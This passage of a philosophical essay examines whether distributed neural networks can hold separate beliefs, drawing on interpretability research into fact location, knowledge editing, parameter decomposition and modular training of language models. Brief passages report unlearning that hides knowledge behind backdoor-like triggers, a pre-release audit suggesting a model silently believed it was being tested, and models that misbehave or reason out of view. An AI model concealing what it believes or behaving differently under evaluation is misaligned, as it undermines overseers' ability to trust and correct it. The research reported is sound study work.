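|---|---|---|
| Mammal with scales, fins or gills | 1 | false |
| Mammal with fur, paws or legs | 2 | true |
| Mammal with fleas | 3 | true |
| Fish with scales, fins or gills | 3 | true |
| Fish with fur, paws or legs | 4 | false |
| Fish with fleas | 5 | false |

The first hidden unit switches on when the total is above 1.5, and the second when it is above 3.5. The output is "true" when the first is on and the second is off. This network classifies all sixteen statements correctly, along with the five that Ramsey and colleagues left out of training. It also classifies "Fish have eggs" correctly without any change to its weights, because the code for that statement gives a total of 2.5. Adding this proposition, which was supposed to make the contrast between Networks A and B vivid, therefore need not change a network that already has the other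 sixteen.

Network A may not have learned this rule, since it has twice as many hidden units as it needs and could have reached another solution. The rule does predict its two reported successes with new statements. The derivation shows only that training did not require the network to store each proposition separately. In the two-unit network, all ten true statements produce the same pattern of hidden activation. No component is specific to dogs, so removing one could not erase only the proposition that dogs have fur.

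A mind that stored sentences might not keep sixteen separate records either. Egan notes that defenders of sentence-like storage distinguish core beliefs, which the mind represents explicitly, from derivative ones, which it does not. Someone who knows which features go with mammals and which with fish can work out that cats lack gills without having stored that as a sentence. The lack of sixteen separate records in Network A is therefore weak evidence that distributed storage prevents separate records.

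Arbitrary facts, such as the location of Henry's car keys, would be a fairer test. One could decide by coin toss which of the sixteen statements count as true, or teach a network which of sixteen dinner guests ordered the soup. Usually no rule much shorter than the full list of answers would then give them all.

A network trained on arbitrary facts would not necessarily store them separately. Murre's random patterns had no rule in common, and learning new ones still damaged the network's memory of the old ones. But if nobody could get a network to store separately the facts that it had to learn individually, that would be better evidence for Ramsey and colleagues than anything in the 1990 paper.

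### Overlap in larger networks

Size has a definite effect on crosstalk when patterns are random. Each pattern is a string of n numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Multiplying two patterns place by place, adding up the products and dividing by n gives 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if they agree in exactly half their places. (The earlier formula for forgetting used the sum without dividing.)

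Each product is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The mean of n independent products has variance 1/n, so the typical overlap (its root mean square) is 1/√n.

| Length n | Typical overlap |
|---|---|
| 4 | .5 |
| 16 | .25 |
| 100 | .1 |
| 10,000 | .01 |

In a network like the four-weight illustration, storing an item with a correct response of 1 changes the response to another probe by the overlap between the two probes. For a random pair of probes, this interference is typically half the size of a correct response with four weights, and 1% with 10,000. The illustration has no interference because its probes have an overlap of 0, which is true of only three in eight random pairs of that length.

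Interference from many items adds up, however. If a network with n weights stores K other random items, each with a correct response of 1 or −1, their combined interference is typically √(K/n). With 2,500 other items and 10,000 weights this is .5, the same as with one other item and four weights. A larger network therefore has less interference only if its number of weights grows faster than the number of items it stores.

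Larger networks also allow far more patterns that are nearly separate. At most four patterns of length 4 can all have zero overlap with each other. By Hoeffding's inequality, every pair among ten billion random patterns of length 10,000 would very probably have an overlap between -.1 and .1. A network with 10,000 weights could not store all ten billion at once, but it could use any modest selection of them with little interference.

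The complaint that Network A is too small has some merit. A network with only four hidden units has few ways to store propositions separately, and a modeller who looks only at such networks may mistake an effect of their size for a general feature of distributed storage.

But the patterns in trained networks are not random. The codes for "Dogs have legs" and "Fish have legs" agree in 12 of their 16 places, so if we replace each 0 with −1, their overlap is (12 − 4)/16 = .5. Repeating each code 625 times gives patterns of length 10,000, and the overlap is still .5. Training can also produce similar hidden patterns for similar statements, and a network needs some of this similarity to generalise from dogs to cats. The calculation for random patterns shows that large networks have room to store propositions almost separately, but not that ordinary training makes them do so. Murre's network with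 20 hidden units remembered old patterns slightly worse than the one with five, which is a reason not to assume that it does.

### What a closer look at hidden units can find

The second of the three conditions is that hidden units have no natural interpretation as symbols. Trained networks often seem to meet it. Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky wrote in 1989 that if you open one up, all you can see is "a big pile of goo". Berkeley quotes this remark in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, then describes a network that turned out to be much more orderly.

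The network had 14 input units, ten hidden units and three output units. Berkeley and four colleagues trained it on 576 short arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B", to identify each argument's type and whether it was valid. They then recorded each hidden unit's activation for every argument. The activations often fell into distinct bands, and the researchers looked for properties that all the arguments in a band shared.

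One hidden unit had three bands of 192 arguments each. Its mean activation was .03 for arguments containing "or", .11 for those containing "if ... then" and .82 for those containing "not both ... and", so the unit evidently detected the logical connective. Other units were harder to interpret. One had a band of 456 arguments with no shared feature that the method could detect.

Every valid argument of the form "If A then B; A; therefore B" put the ten hidden units into the same combination of bands. The properties behind this combination almost matched the textbook rule. The only missing condition was that B must be negated in both the first premise and the conclusion or in neither. The network didn't learn to check this because its training examples never required it to. Network A's examples likewise determined how much it had to learn.

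The result comes from one network, and the researchers had designed their method for the bell-shaped activation function its hidden units used. A unit that detects "or" is also not a belief. Still, the result gives less reason to conclude that there is nothing to find when a first look at the weights is unpromising.

Berkeley also cites the psychologist Michael McCloskey, who argued in 1991 that a network nobody can analyse in detail should not count as a theory of human cognition. This makes the second and third conditions harder to combine, because they require a network whose units are hard to interpret as symbols but which still competes with other psychological theories. The conditions are compatible, since one might understand a network mathematically without finding any symbols in it. But a modeller who does not know how the network reaches its answers has not yet offered a rival to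 an explanation in terms of beliefs.

### What it means to win by default

Ramsey and colleagues reply that they defend only a conditional, which stands even if the models fail. This is a fair answer to the complaint about scale. It also answers critics who point out that Henry can learn where his keys are without massive retraining.

They also have another answer to the second complaint. In his 1994 review, Stich distinguishes a modest interpretation of trained networks, in which only the finished network resembles the mind, from a developmentally realistic one, in which the training also resembles human learning. The 1990 argument about which beliefs are active requires only the modest interpretation.

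The reply fails against a critic who thinks that other networks meeting the same three conditions store propositions separably. Suppose human memory is one of these networks. Memory is then distributed and subsymbolic, and the network is a correct cognitive model of it, so the conditional's antecedent is true. But people still have separate beliefs, so its consequent is false, and so is the conditional.

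Ramsey and colleagues could avoid this by counting a network as widely distributed only if no method can isolate its propositions, but they did not show that Network A meets that standard.

They could also make a smaller claim. They admit that their conditions don't sharply define a class of networks, and say it is enough for their purposes if "a significant class" of networks is incompatible with propositional modularity. Stich later described the argument in equally limited terms, as being about "certain sorts of connectionist models" in 1991 and "certain connectionist models of the mind" in 1994.

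A small network can support this limited claim more easily, but the claim is less useful to an eliminativist. An eliminativist would have to show that human memory is distributed and subsymbolic, and also that it is the kind that keeps no separate beliefs.

The two sides therefore have unequal burdens of proof. One tiny network can refute a universal principle, as Forster and Saidel saw, but it is weak evidence about what most networks are like. Network A could at best show that some distributed networks lack separate beliefs. But critics take on the same burden if they claim that distributed networks usually do have separate beliefs.

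In his 1994 review, Stich also questions the premise about common sense. He writes that philosophers, himself included, have argued about what ordinary people take beliefs to be as if they could settle the question by reflection alone. He thinks it would take serious empirical work, just as psychologists had to run experiments to discover people's surprising intuitions about how objects move.

No network of any size could supply that evidence. Corbí therefore attacks the conditional without relying on the size of the networks. He argues that people ordinarily take beliefs to be partly dependent on one another and only partly discrete. If he is right, Ramsey and colleagues were looking for more separation in Network A than ordinary beliefs require.

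### From trained networks to minds

In 1991, Hugh Clapin questioned what the 1990 example proves. He reads Ramsey and colleagues as arguing that central assumptions of folk psychology are false because there is a network that behaves in an interesting way but contains no readily identifiable symbols. Clapin agrees that the behaviour may be interesting and the symbols hard to identify, but denies that this is a reason to give up folk psychology. He thinks such networks could supplement a theory that includes beliefs.

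Clapin is right that the existence of such a network shows little about people, who may do the same task in another way. Ramsey and colleagues can answer that their conditional already supposes that such networks are correct models of memory. They can add that they are looking for separate causes, which need not be symbols. Clapin's criticism is strongest against anyone who treats Network A itself as evidence about human memory.

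Berkeley explains why doing the same task as people is not enough to show how people do it. He says that pocket calculators multiply by repeated halving and doubling. To multiply 13 by 12, one halves 13 repeatedly, ignoring remainders, to get 13, 6, 3 and 1, and doubles 12 to get 12, 24, 48 and 96. Adding the numbers in the second list that match odd numbers in the first gives 12 + 48 + 96 = 156. The method taught in schools gives the same answer by different steps, so studying the calculator would not reveal how people multiply.

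Following Zenon Pylyshyn, Berkeley calls two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also compute those outputs in the same way. Only strong equivalence justifies direct inferences from a model to a mind. Backpropagation is biologically implausible, so there is little reason to assume that a network trained with it is strongly equivalent to a brain.

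Berkeley is still fairly hopeful about such networks. Evolution often produces untidy solutions, like the panda's false thumb, which is an extended wrist bone. Researchers learn to prefer elegant designs, but backpropagation isn't biased toward elegance, so it may find solutions more like those in brains. This argument is weak by itself, because two untidy solutions to the same problem can be completely different.

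He suggests a better way to narrow the possibilities. If every network that learns a task depends on the same properties of the input, researchers can test whether people depend on them too. Ramsey and colleagues trained only two networks. Training several hundred from different random weights would show how often networks rely on something like the rule about mammals and fish. Repeating the experiment with arbitrary facts would help show whether inseparable storage is typical of such networks or came from the task.

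## Evidence from large trained models

Researchers have studied much the same questions in language models. They have tried to find where a model stores a single fact, to change that fact without disturbing others, and to identify which stored information a particular answer depends on. Few of them had the 1990 argument in mind, so their results bear on it only indirectly, but the models are large and nobody built them to illustrate a philosophical thesis.

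Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a long list of numbers called its hidden state. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feedforward network works on each token separately. Both add their results to the hidden state:

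new hidden state = old hidden state + attention's contribution + feedforward network's contribution.

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. The feedforward networks resemble Network A. One set of weights leads into a row of hidden units, usually called neurons, and a second set leads out of them. But every layer has its own feedforward network, with thousands of neurons instead of four.

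### Tracing one fact

GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, can complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find which parts of the model produce such answers. The method runs the model three times. The first run is normal, and the researchers record every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that encode "Space Needle", so the model usually fails to produce "Seattle". The third run has the same noise, but the researchers restore one hidden state to its value from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried information about the answer.

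Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name (roughly "Needle"), brought back 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from the feedforward networks in the middle layers, and little came from attention. They concluded that these networks retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes its name.

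Causal tracing avoids Stich's objection to the removal test, which was that a spare belief can hide the effect of the one actually used. The noise in causal tracing damages the spare routes too, so they cannot hide that effect. But tracing can lead to the opposite mistake, because a state that carried the answer in the normal run, but that later layers did not need, would still bring the answer back once everything else was damaged. Tracing shows that a state can produce the answer, not that the model relied on it. Clouseau's idle belief about the hotel could likewise have led him to his conclusion, although he did not use it.

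### Writing a fact into shared weights

Meng and colleagues then changed a model's facts directly, which is called knowledge editing. They treated the second set of weights in one feedforward network as a memory. Its input, the pattern of neuron activations, is a key (k), and its output is a value (v) that the network adds to the hidden state. If W is the matrix (table) of these weights, then v = Wk.

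To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they first find the key for "Space Needle", averaging over 50 short random texts that end with the name. They then search for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing as little as possible how it completes "Space Needle is a". Finally they change the weights so that the key k\* produces v\*:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

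The difference v\* − Wk\* is the error in the current value. C records how strongly each neuron is usually active, and which neurons tend to be active together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse steers the change away from patterns that other inputs often use. The formula also gives the side effect on any other key k:

change in value for k = (v\* − Wk\*) × ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

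As in the earlier formula for forgetting, the damage here is the error multiplied by an overlap, but common patterns count for less in this overlap.

To see how this helps, consider a case with two neurons and one output, where the first neuron's activation has an average square of 4, the second's has an average square of 1, and the two are unrelated. The new key is (1, 1). If we ignored C, we would change each weight by half the error. The formula changes the first weight by a fifth of the error and the second by four fifths. Both methods correct the response to the new key, but the response to an old key of (1, 0) shifts by half the error if we ignore C and by a fifth if we use the formula.

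On a standard set of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% afterwards. Each edit is confined to a matrix in one layer, but it slightly changes practically all of that matrix's weights, of which there are about ten million. These weights also help to store everything else the layer contributes. Anyone who kept a record of the added term could subtract it and restore the old model exactly.

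Like the four-weight illustration, a large trained network can therefore hold an item that is spread over shared weights and that a modeller can add or delete separately. But the researchers inserted this item themselves. Nobody has the term that would have to be subtracted to delete a fact the model learned in training.

### Changing a fact without finding it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the success of these edits shows that the facts were stored at the edited locations. It used GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and 652 facts that the model already recalled correctly. If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits at a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing places there.

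Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing had located the fact. The researchers scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, the correlation between this score and the tracing result was −.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits worked almost equally well at every layer they tried except the last, even for facts that tracing had located elsewhere.

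An edit may add a new signal strong enough to override the old fact without changing how the old fact is stored. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. If so, we should expect edits to work at many layers, but their success then can't confirm that a fact was stored in one layer rather than another.

The difference between overriding and replacing matters for propositional modularity. When Henry forgets where his keys are, he loses the belief rather than keeping it and acquiring something that stops him from using it. Work on "unlearning", which aims to make models forget dangerous knowledge, suggests that models often keep the knowledge but are prevented from using it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget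 material on cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Some seemed to work like a backdoor, a mechanism that switches a behaviour on when the input contains a certain trigger.

Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, helps to explain why removal is hard. Shone and Dunlap report that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after changes to many neurons. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, pushes the output towards "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron would weaken two unrelated facts and might not erase either. This is quite close to the widely distributed storage that Ramsey and colleagues described.

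One large difference is that, as Shone and Dunlap found, the neurons behind a fact generally stand for concepts related to it. Although the fact is spread across neurons, someone who inspects them can often tell what it is about.

### Side effects and implied facts

A person who learns a new fact changes some other beliefs and leaves most of them alone. Researchers test whether an edited model does the same with RippleEdits, a set of questions to ask it after an edit. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces an editing method of the same name, gives results for 100 single edits to facts about well-known people and things, which are harder to edit cleanly than facts about obscure ones. It compares its method with MEMIT, which succeeded the method of Meng and colleagues and spreads an edit over several layers, and with AlphaEdit, which restricts an edit to directions that barely overlap with a sample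 of knowledge it should preserve.

| Share of correct answers after an edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new fact, with another name for its subject | .13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Other correct answers to the edited question | .07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Other facts about the same subject | .22 | .60 | .50 |
| Facts that follow logically from the new one | .19 | .21 | .26 |
| Two-step questions that go on from the new answer | .26 | .48 | .50 |
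| Two-step questions that lead to the edited subject | .00 | .00 | .00 |

The second row covers questions with several right answers. If someone edits a model to give a singer an extra brother, the model should still give the singer's real siblings as answers. The fourth row includes the reverse fact, that the singer is now the brother's sibling. The last row could include a question about the siblings of the person who recorded a certain album, where the model has to identify the singer from the album before it can use the edit.

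The two newer methods did far better than MEMIT at applying the new fact when its subject went by another name, and at preserving other correct answers to the edited question. They scored much lower on other facts about the same subject, and no method got more than about a quarter of the logical consequences right. The zeros in the last row are so uniform that the choice of questions may partly explain them.

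All these scores need some caution. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran the same kind of test on models that fill in masked words in a flexible order. The benchmark counts only edits that pass an initial check, so methods that fail the check more often are scored on a different set of edits. When the researchers compared two versions of the same model on edits that both had passed, the scores for logical consequences were .33 for one model, based on nine edits, and .50 for another, based on eight.

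Earlier work found the same weakness. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that in the original work on RippleEdits, methods that change weights handled fewer than half of the ripple effects correctly, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Evidently the models can often work out the consequences of a fact given in the prompt, so the problem lies in what a weight edit changes, not in a general inability to reason.

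One explanation is that the model never stored the fact and its consequences together. Training text presents the same information in many forms, and a model may store "the singer's brother" and "the brother's sibling" as separate associations. Editing one would then leave the other unchanged. The stored items would be discrete, but each would be less than a full belief. By Egan's point about immediate consequences, someone who doesn't believe the keys are somewhere cold hardly believes they are in the refrigerator.

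Editing one fact also disturbs unrelated facts. Most tests look for damage only one or two steps from the edited subject, but *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) shows that the effects reach much further, including into other domains. It predicts the damage from how entangled the model's internal representations of two facts are. Averaged over several models and editing methods, its predictions correlated 62.2% better with the observed damage than those of an earlier measure. The paper also maps this entanglement for 11,427 facts, so that anyone editing a model can see which other facts to protect. Such a map would be unnecessary if each fact were stored separately. The result fits the formula above, in which damage depends on overlap, since facts about unrelated subjects can overlap.

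Editing therefore gives functional discreteness mixed support. Researchers can change a model's direct answer about one fact without changing most other answers, which is more than anyone did with Network A. But the edited fact doesn't behave much like a belief, because few of the answers that should follow from it change, and the old fact may remain in the model.

### Splitting trained weights into components

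Editing adds a new component to the weights. Parameter decomposition is the more ambitious project of finding the components that training put there. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced one form of it, and two refinements have followed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest, which is the first of the three methods applied to a complete language model.

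The method looks for components that add up to the model's weights. Each component should be simple, and as few as possible should be needed for any given input. In practice, the researchers build the components from pieces that each read one pattern from a layer's input and write one pattern to its output. Each piece has the same mathematical form as the term that Meng and colleagues add when they edit a fact.

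It must also be possible to remove any selection of the components that an input doesn't need, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Removing them all at once would be too weak a test. If one component adds 1 to the output and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. An earlier version of the method used random selections. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the selections whose removal changes the output most, and train the components to reduce that change.

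This is a stricter version of the removal test than the one item 2 had to pass in the four-weight illustration. It bears on the third step of the 1990 argument, that no stored proposition can be active while another is idle. If the method works, most components of a trained network's weights are idle, in a precise sense, on any given input, even though they share weights with the active ones.

The four-weight illustration also shows that more than one answer can meet the requirements, and that the answer depends on the sample of inputs. We can take its two probes as the only inputs and add a preference for components that few inputs need, so that we don't simply leave the weights in one piece. The two original items, (.25, .25, .25, .25) and (.125, −.125, .125, −.125), then meet all the requirements, but (.25, .375, .25, .125) and (.125, −.25, .125, 0) meet them equally well. (A component's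 share of a weight can be negative even if the weight is positive overall, which *Interpretability in Parameter Space* expressly allows.) If we use the four probes of the identical network instead, four components, one for each probe, meet the requirements best.

A large sample of real text makes ties of this kind less likely. It also settles a question that the identical networks left open, because the method assigns them the same components whenever they receive the same inputs, whatever each learned in the past. It is still fair to ask whether the causes of a conclusion should depend on which other inputs are typical. Bushnaq and colleagues write that perfectly behaved components would be strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but that one would first have to accept that networks larger than toy models have such mechanisms.

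The model the researchers took apart has 67 million weights in four layers, nearly a million times as many weights as Network A but far fewer than the models people use every day. Many of the components were easy to interpret, and some spanned several of the parallel units ("heads") that carry out attention. Two components together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also traced how the model chooses between "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets, and they rewrote by hand the part that predicts words for emotions.

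The components in these examples are mostly skills and rules of grammar. A component that helps to close brackets isn't true or false, and nothing in the examples corresponds to the proposition that dogs have fur. The results therefore support the claim that shared weights can have separately active components, which Ramsey and colleagues thought impossible for propositions. They don't yet show that any of these components is a proposition.

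Interpretable components can also be an illusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues point out that several popular methods, including some that intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. They therefore want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to ask whether the data could single out one explanation at all. In the small example of the four weights, the data could not single out either of the two ways of dividing them.

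### Texas between Dallas and Austin

The clearest evidence that one piece of information can affect a model's output on a particular occasion comes from activations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, arrives at "Austin" when asked to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The model might take the same steps before it produces any words, or it might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

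The model's own neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers replaced its feedforward networks with a trained substitute containing 30 million units called features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often matches a recognisable concept. The researchers then traced which features affected which others and grouped features with related meanings. In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour the output "Austin".

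To check the diagram, the researchers intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features that prompt the model to name a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model answered with something that wasn't a capital. In the most informative experiment, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, which they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", even though the sentence still mentioned Dallas.

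With Network A, nobody could say whether the answer to "Cats have legs" came from what the network had learned about cats' paws or about dogs' legs. Here, an intermediate state has an identifiable meaning and affects the answer as one would expect from that meaning. Once California replaced Texas, the model's information about California's capital, not Texas's, determined the answer, though both presumably remained in the weights throughout. This is about as close as anyone has come to observing one stored fact affect an answer while a related one does not.

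The California features also came from a sentence about a different city and still worked. Unlike the word representations in Elman's network, they seem to play the same role in at least these two contexts. A state must do this to appear in general laws, and Ramsey and colleagues thought that distributed networks had no such states.

Another experiment in the same study separates having a state from using it at a given moment. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit", features for that word were already active at the line break before that line. Interfering with these features changed how the line ended only when it was done at the line break.

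This evidence has considerable limits. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successes. Their replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly, and it takes the attention patterns as given without explaining them. They suppressed features by pushing them to negative values, which is a stronger intervention than removing them. Language models of 2024 were also uneven at silent two-step recall, doing well when the missing link was a country and very badly when it was a year.

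The model also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so, as in the Clouseau case, two routes lead to the same conclusion. Swapping the state was enough to change the answer, so the two-step route must have outweighed the direct one. Both routes seem to have contributed, but unequally, which is also how the four-weight network treated mixed inputs. This will not satisfy anyone who insists that each belief either played a part or did not, but a human detective's beliefs might also contribute unequally to his conclusion.

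### From concepts to beliefs

Texas is a concept, and a concept by itself is neither true nor false. Attributing a belief to the model also requires a proposition, such as that Dallas is in Texas, and some reason to think that the model accepts the proposition and doesn't merely represent it. The features for Dallas, Texas and "capital" would presumably be active for both "Dallas is the capital of Texas" and "Dallas is not the capital of Texas". Network A had the same problem on a smaller scale, because false statements also produced patterns in its hidden units.

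Chalmers (2025) discusses this gap in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that explaining AI systems requires interpreting them in terms of propositional attitudes, as we do with people. His central challenge is "thought logging", building a system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time. An ideal log would list what the AI believes and wants and how probable it considers various things. Chalmers assesses how well current methods, and philosophical theories of what gives a mental state its content, serve this aim.

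Recent work has made concepts look easier to find. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are its natural parts. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of these have one main job in Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, and that another 7% have two related ones. His colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al. (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons were active on few inputs and that short descriptions could capture what they do. One neuron they describe responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.

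If this is right, large language models fail the second of the three conditions in the 1990 argument, that hidden units have no natural interpretation as symbols, and the conditional would not apply to them. However, the estimates depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models must keep active on a token for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

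Even a neuron that responded only to Colorado would represent a concept, not a belief about Colorado. A method that produces whole sentences comes closer to what Chalmers asks for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation pattern in words and a second copy to rebuild the pattern from the description. Both copies score better when the rebuilt pattern is more accurate. When Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, some descriptions suggested that the model believed it was being tested, though it had not said so.

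Believing that I am being tested is an attitude toward a proposition, so this description looks like an entry in a thought log. But the training rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the pattern, whether or not they are true, so the researchers checked the cases by other means. The descriptions also concern only what is active at the moment, so they don't show how the model stores the thousands of beliefs it isn't using. And since each description covers a whole pattern, it doesn't show that the part about being tested affected what the model did.

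### The state of the search in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now puts more weight on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to reach, while work on putting a model's internal activity into words was progressing better. The team also changed its priorities because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and some have misbehaved in ways that need investigating now. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues.

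*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a transformer with a single layer. The model's features have to share a limited number of channels, so strong connections appear between unrelated features. These connections are useless or harmful, much like crosstalk, a problem that would have been familiar in 1990. Even someone who knew exactly which features the model uses would therefore find "beliefs" in its weights that play no part in anything it does. To tell a real connection from an accidental one, Turner and colleagues measure its effect on the model's output.

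An incomplete account supports neither side by itself. Ramsey and colleagues inferred that there were no separate propositions because they failed to find any, and the failure to explain large models fully is no better as evidence. Of the three parts of propositional modularity, the causal part has the most support so far, at least for active states. In the Texas experiment, researchers identified a meaningful state and replaced it, and the model gave the answer that the replacement's meaning predicted. The support for meaning is good for concepts, weak for whole propositions and weaker still for attitudes to them.

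Functional discreteness has the least support, and the 1990 argument was mainly about it. Its example was Henry, who forgot one fact during a nap and nothing else. No one has yet removed a fact that a large model learned in ordinary training, along with its immediate consequences, from the model's weights while leaving everything else as it was.

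## Large networks designed to keep knowledge separable

Removing knowledge cleanly may be easier if a model's designers plan for it before training. Several groups now build or train language models so that chosen knowledge collects in a part they can switch off, usually so they can delete dangerous, private or copyrighted material. Forster and Saidel also designed their network to have separable items. The new models are much larger, so researchers can use them to test whether Ramsey's dilemma, that a network's items are discrete or distributed but never both, still holds in large networks.

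### A place for each topic

In ordinary backpropagation, an example can change any weight that contributed to the error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to block some of these changes. The signal travels forward as usual, but on the way back the training program multiplies the error signal at chosen points by a mask, usually 1 or 0. A 0 stops the example from changing the weights behind that point. A modeller can therefore choose which weights each example updates by giving different examples different masks.

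Cloud and colleagues tried to keep knowledge separable in a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then redraws them. They sent the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other half. A separate decoder that saw only the second half could redraw 5 to 9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

They also trained a language model with 700 million weights, sending 20 words and word parts related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those neurons. The table shows how much this raised the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For the last column, they briefly trained the damaged model on ordinary text, then tried to reteach it virology from two samples.

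| Text | Rise in loss after deletion | Rise after repair and reteaching |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.687 | .182 |
| Virology, not counting the 20 routed words | 1.638 | .171 |
| Ordinary educational text | 1.939 | .032 |

Deletion alone harmed the model's performance on ordinary text more than on virology. The loss became specific to virology only after the researchers repaired the rest. Henry, by contrast, forgot where his keys were without needing any repair. The second row is more encouraging because it shows that the neurons had also come to store knowledge of virology beyond the 20 words.

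*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) reports similar damage in its own tests of gradient masking and explains that the rest of the network comes to depend on the special neurons because they are switched on while it trains. A later version of gradient routing, described in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), avoids much of this damage by switching the special weights off during part of the training on other material, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and sent biology to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. With those parts deleted, the model predicted biology articles worse than a model that had never trained on them, while its loss on general topics rose only as much as if it had received 5% less training. Restoring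 its normal performance on biology took 92 million tokens of biology training, compared with 13 million for a model treated with a standard unlearning method. This suggests that deletion removed most of the knowledge rather than hiding it.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each topic a small feedforward network of its own, called a module, beside the main one in every layer. The layer's output is a sum:

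output = main network + m₁ × virology module + m₂ × cybersecurity module + …

Each m is 1 or 0, so an operator can choose any combination of topics. The other two modules held knowledge of nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching a module off had much the same effect as training a new model without that topic, and performance on general text stayed close to normal.

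These modules contribute to a sum, as the two items in the four-weight illustration did. But those items shared all their weights, while each module has weights that no other module uses, so the topics are discrete because they are localist. Within the virology module, thousands of facts about viruses share weights in the usual way, and nobody knows how to remove just one of them. Ramsey's complaint fits this design almost perfectly, since nothing it stores is both discrete and distributed.

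A topic is also much less specific than a belief. Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train both bear on the butler's story. If he had a module for that story, the two beliefs would switch on and off together, and an observer who saw the module active couldn't tell which belief he had used. Virology includes vocabulary and skills as well as facts, so it can't be true or false as a belief can, and much of what a model needs to predict a text on virology is ordinary English. In a test with children's stories, Roland and colleagues found that a model that had never seen stories on one topic still predicted them as well as an ordinary model does after 65% of its training.

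### Six million articles in one pool of neurons

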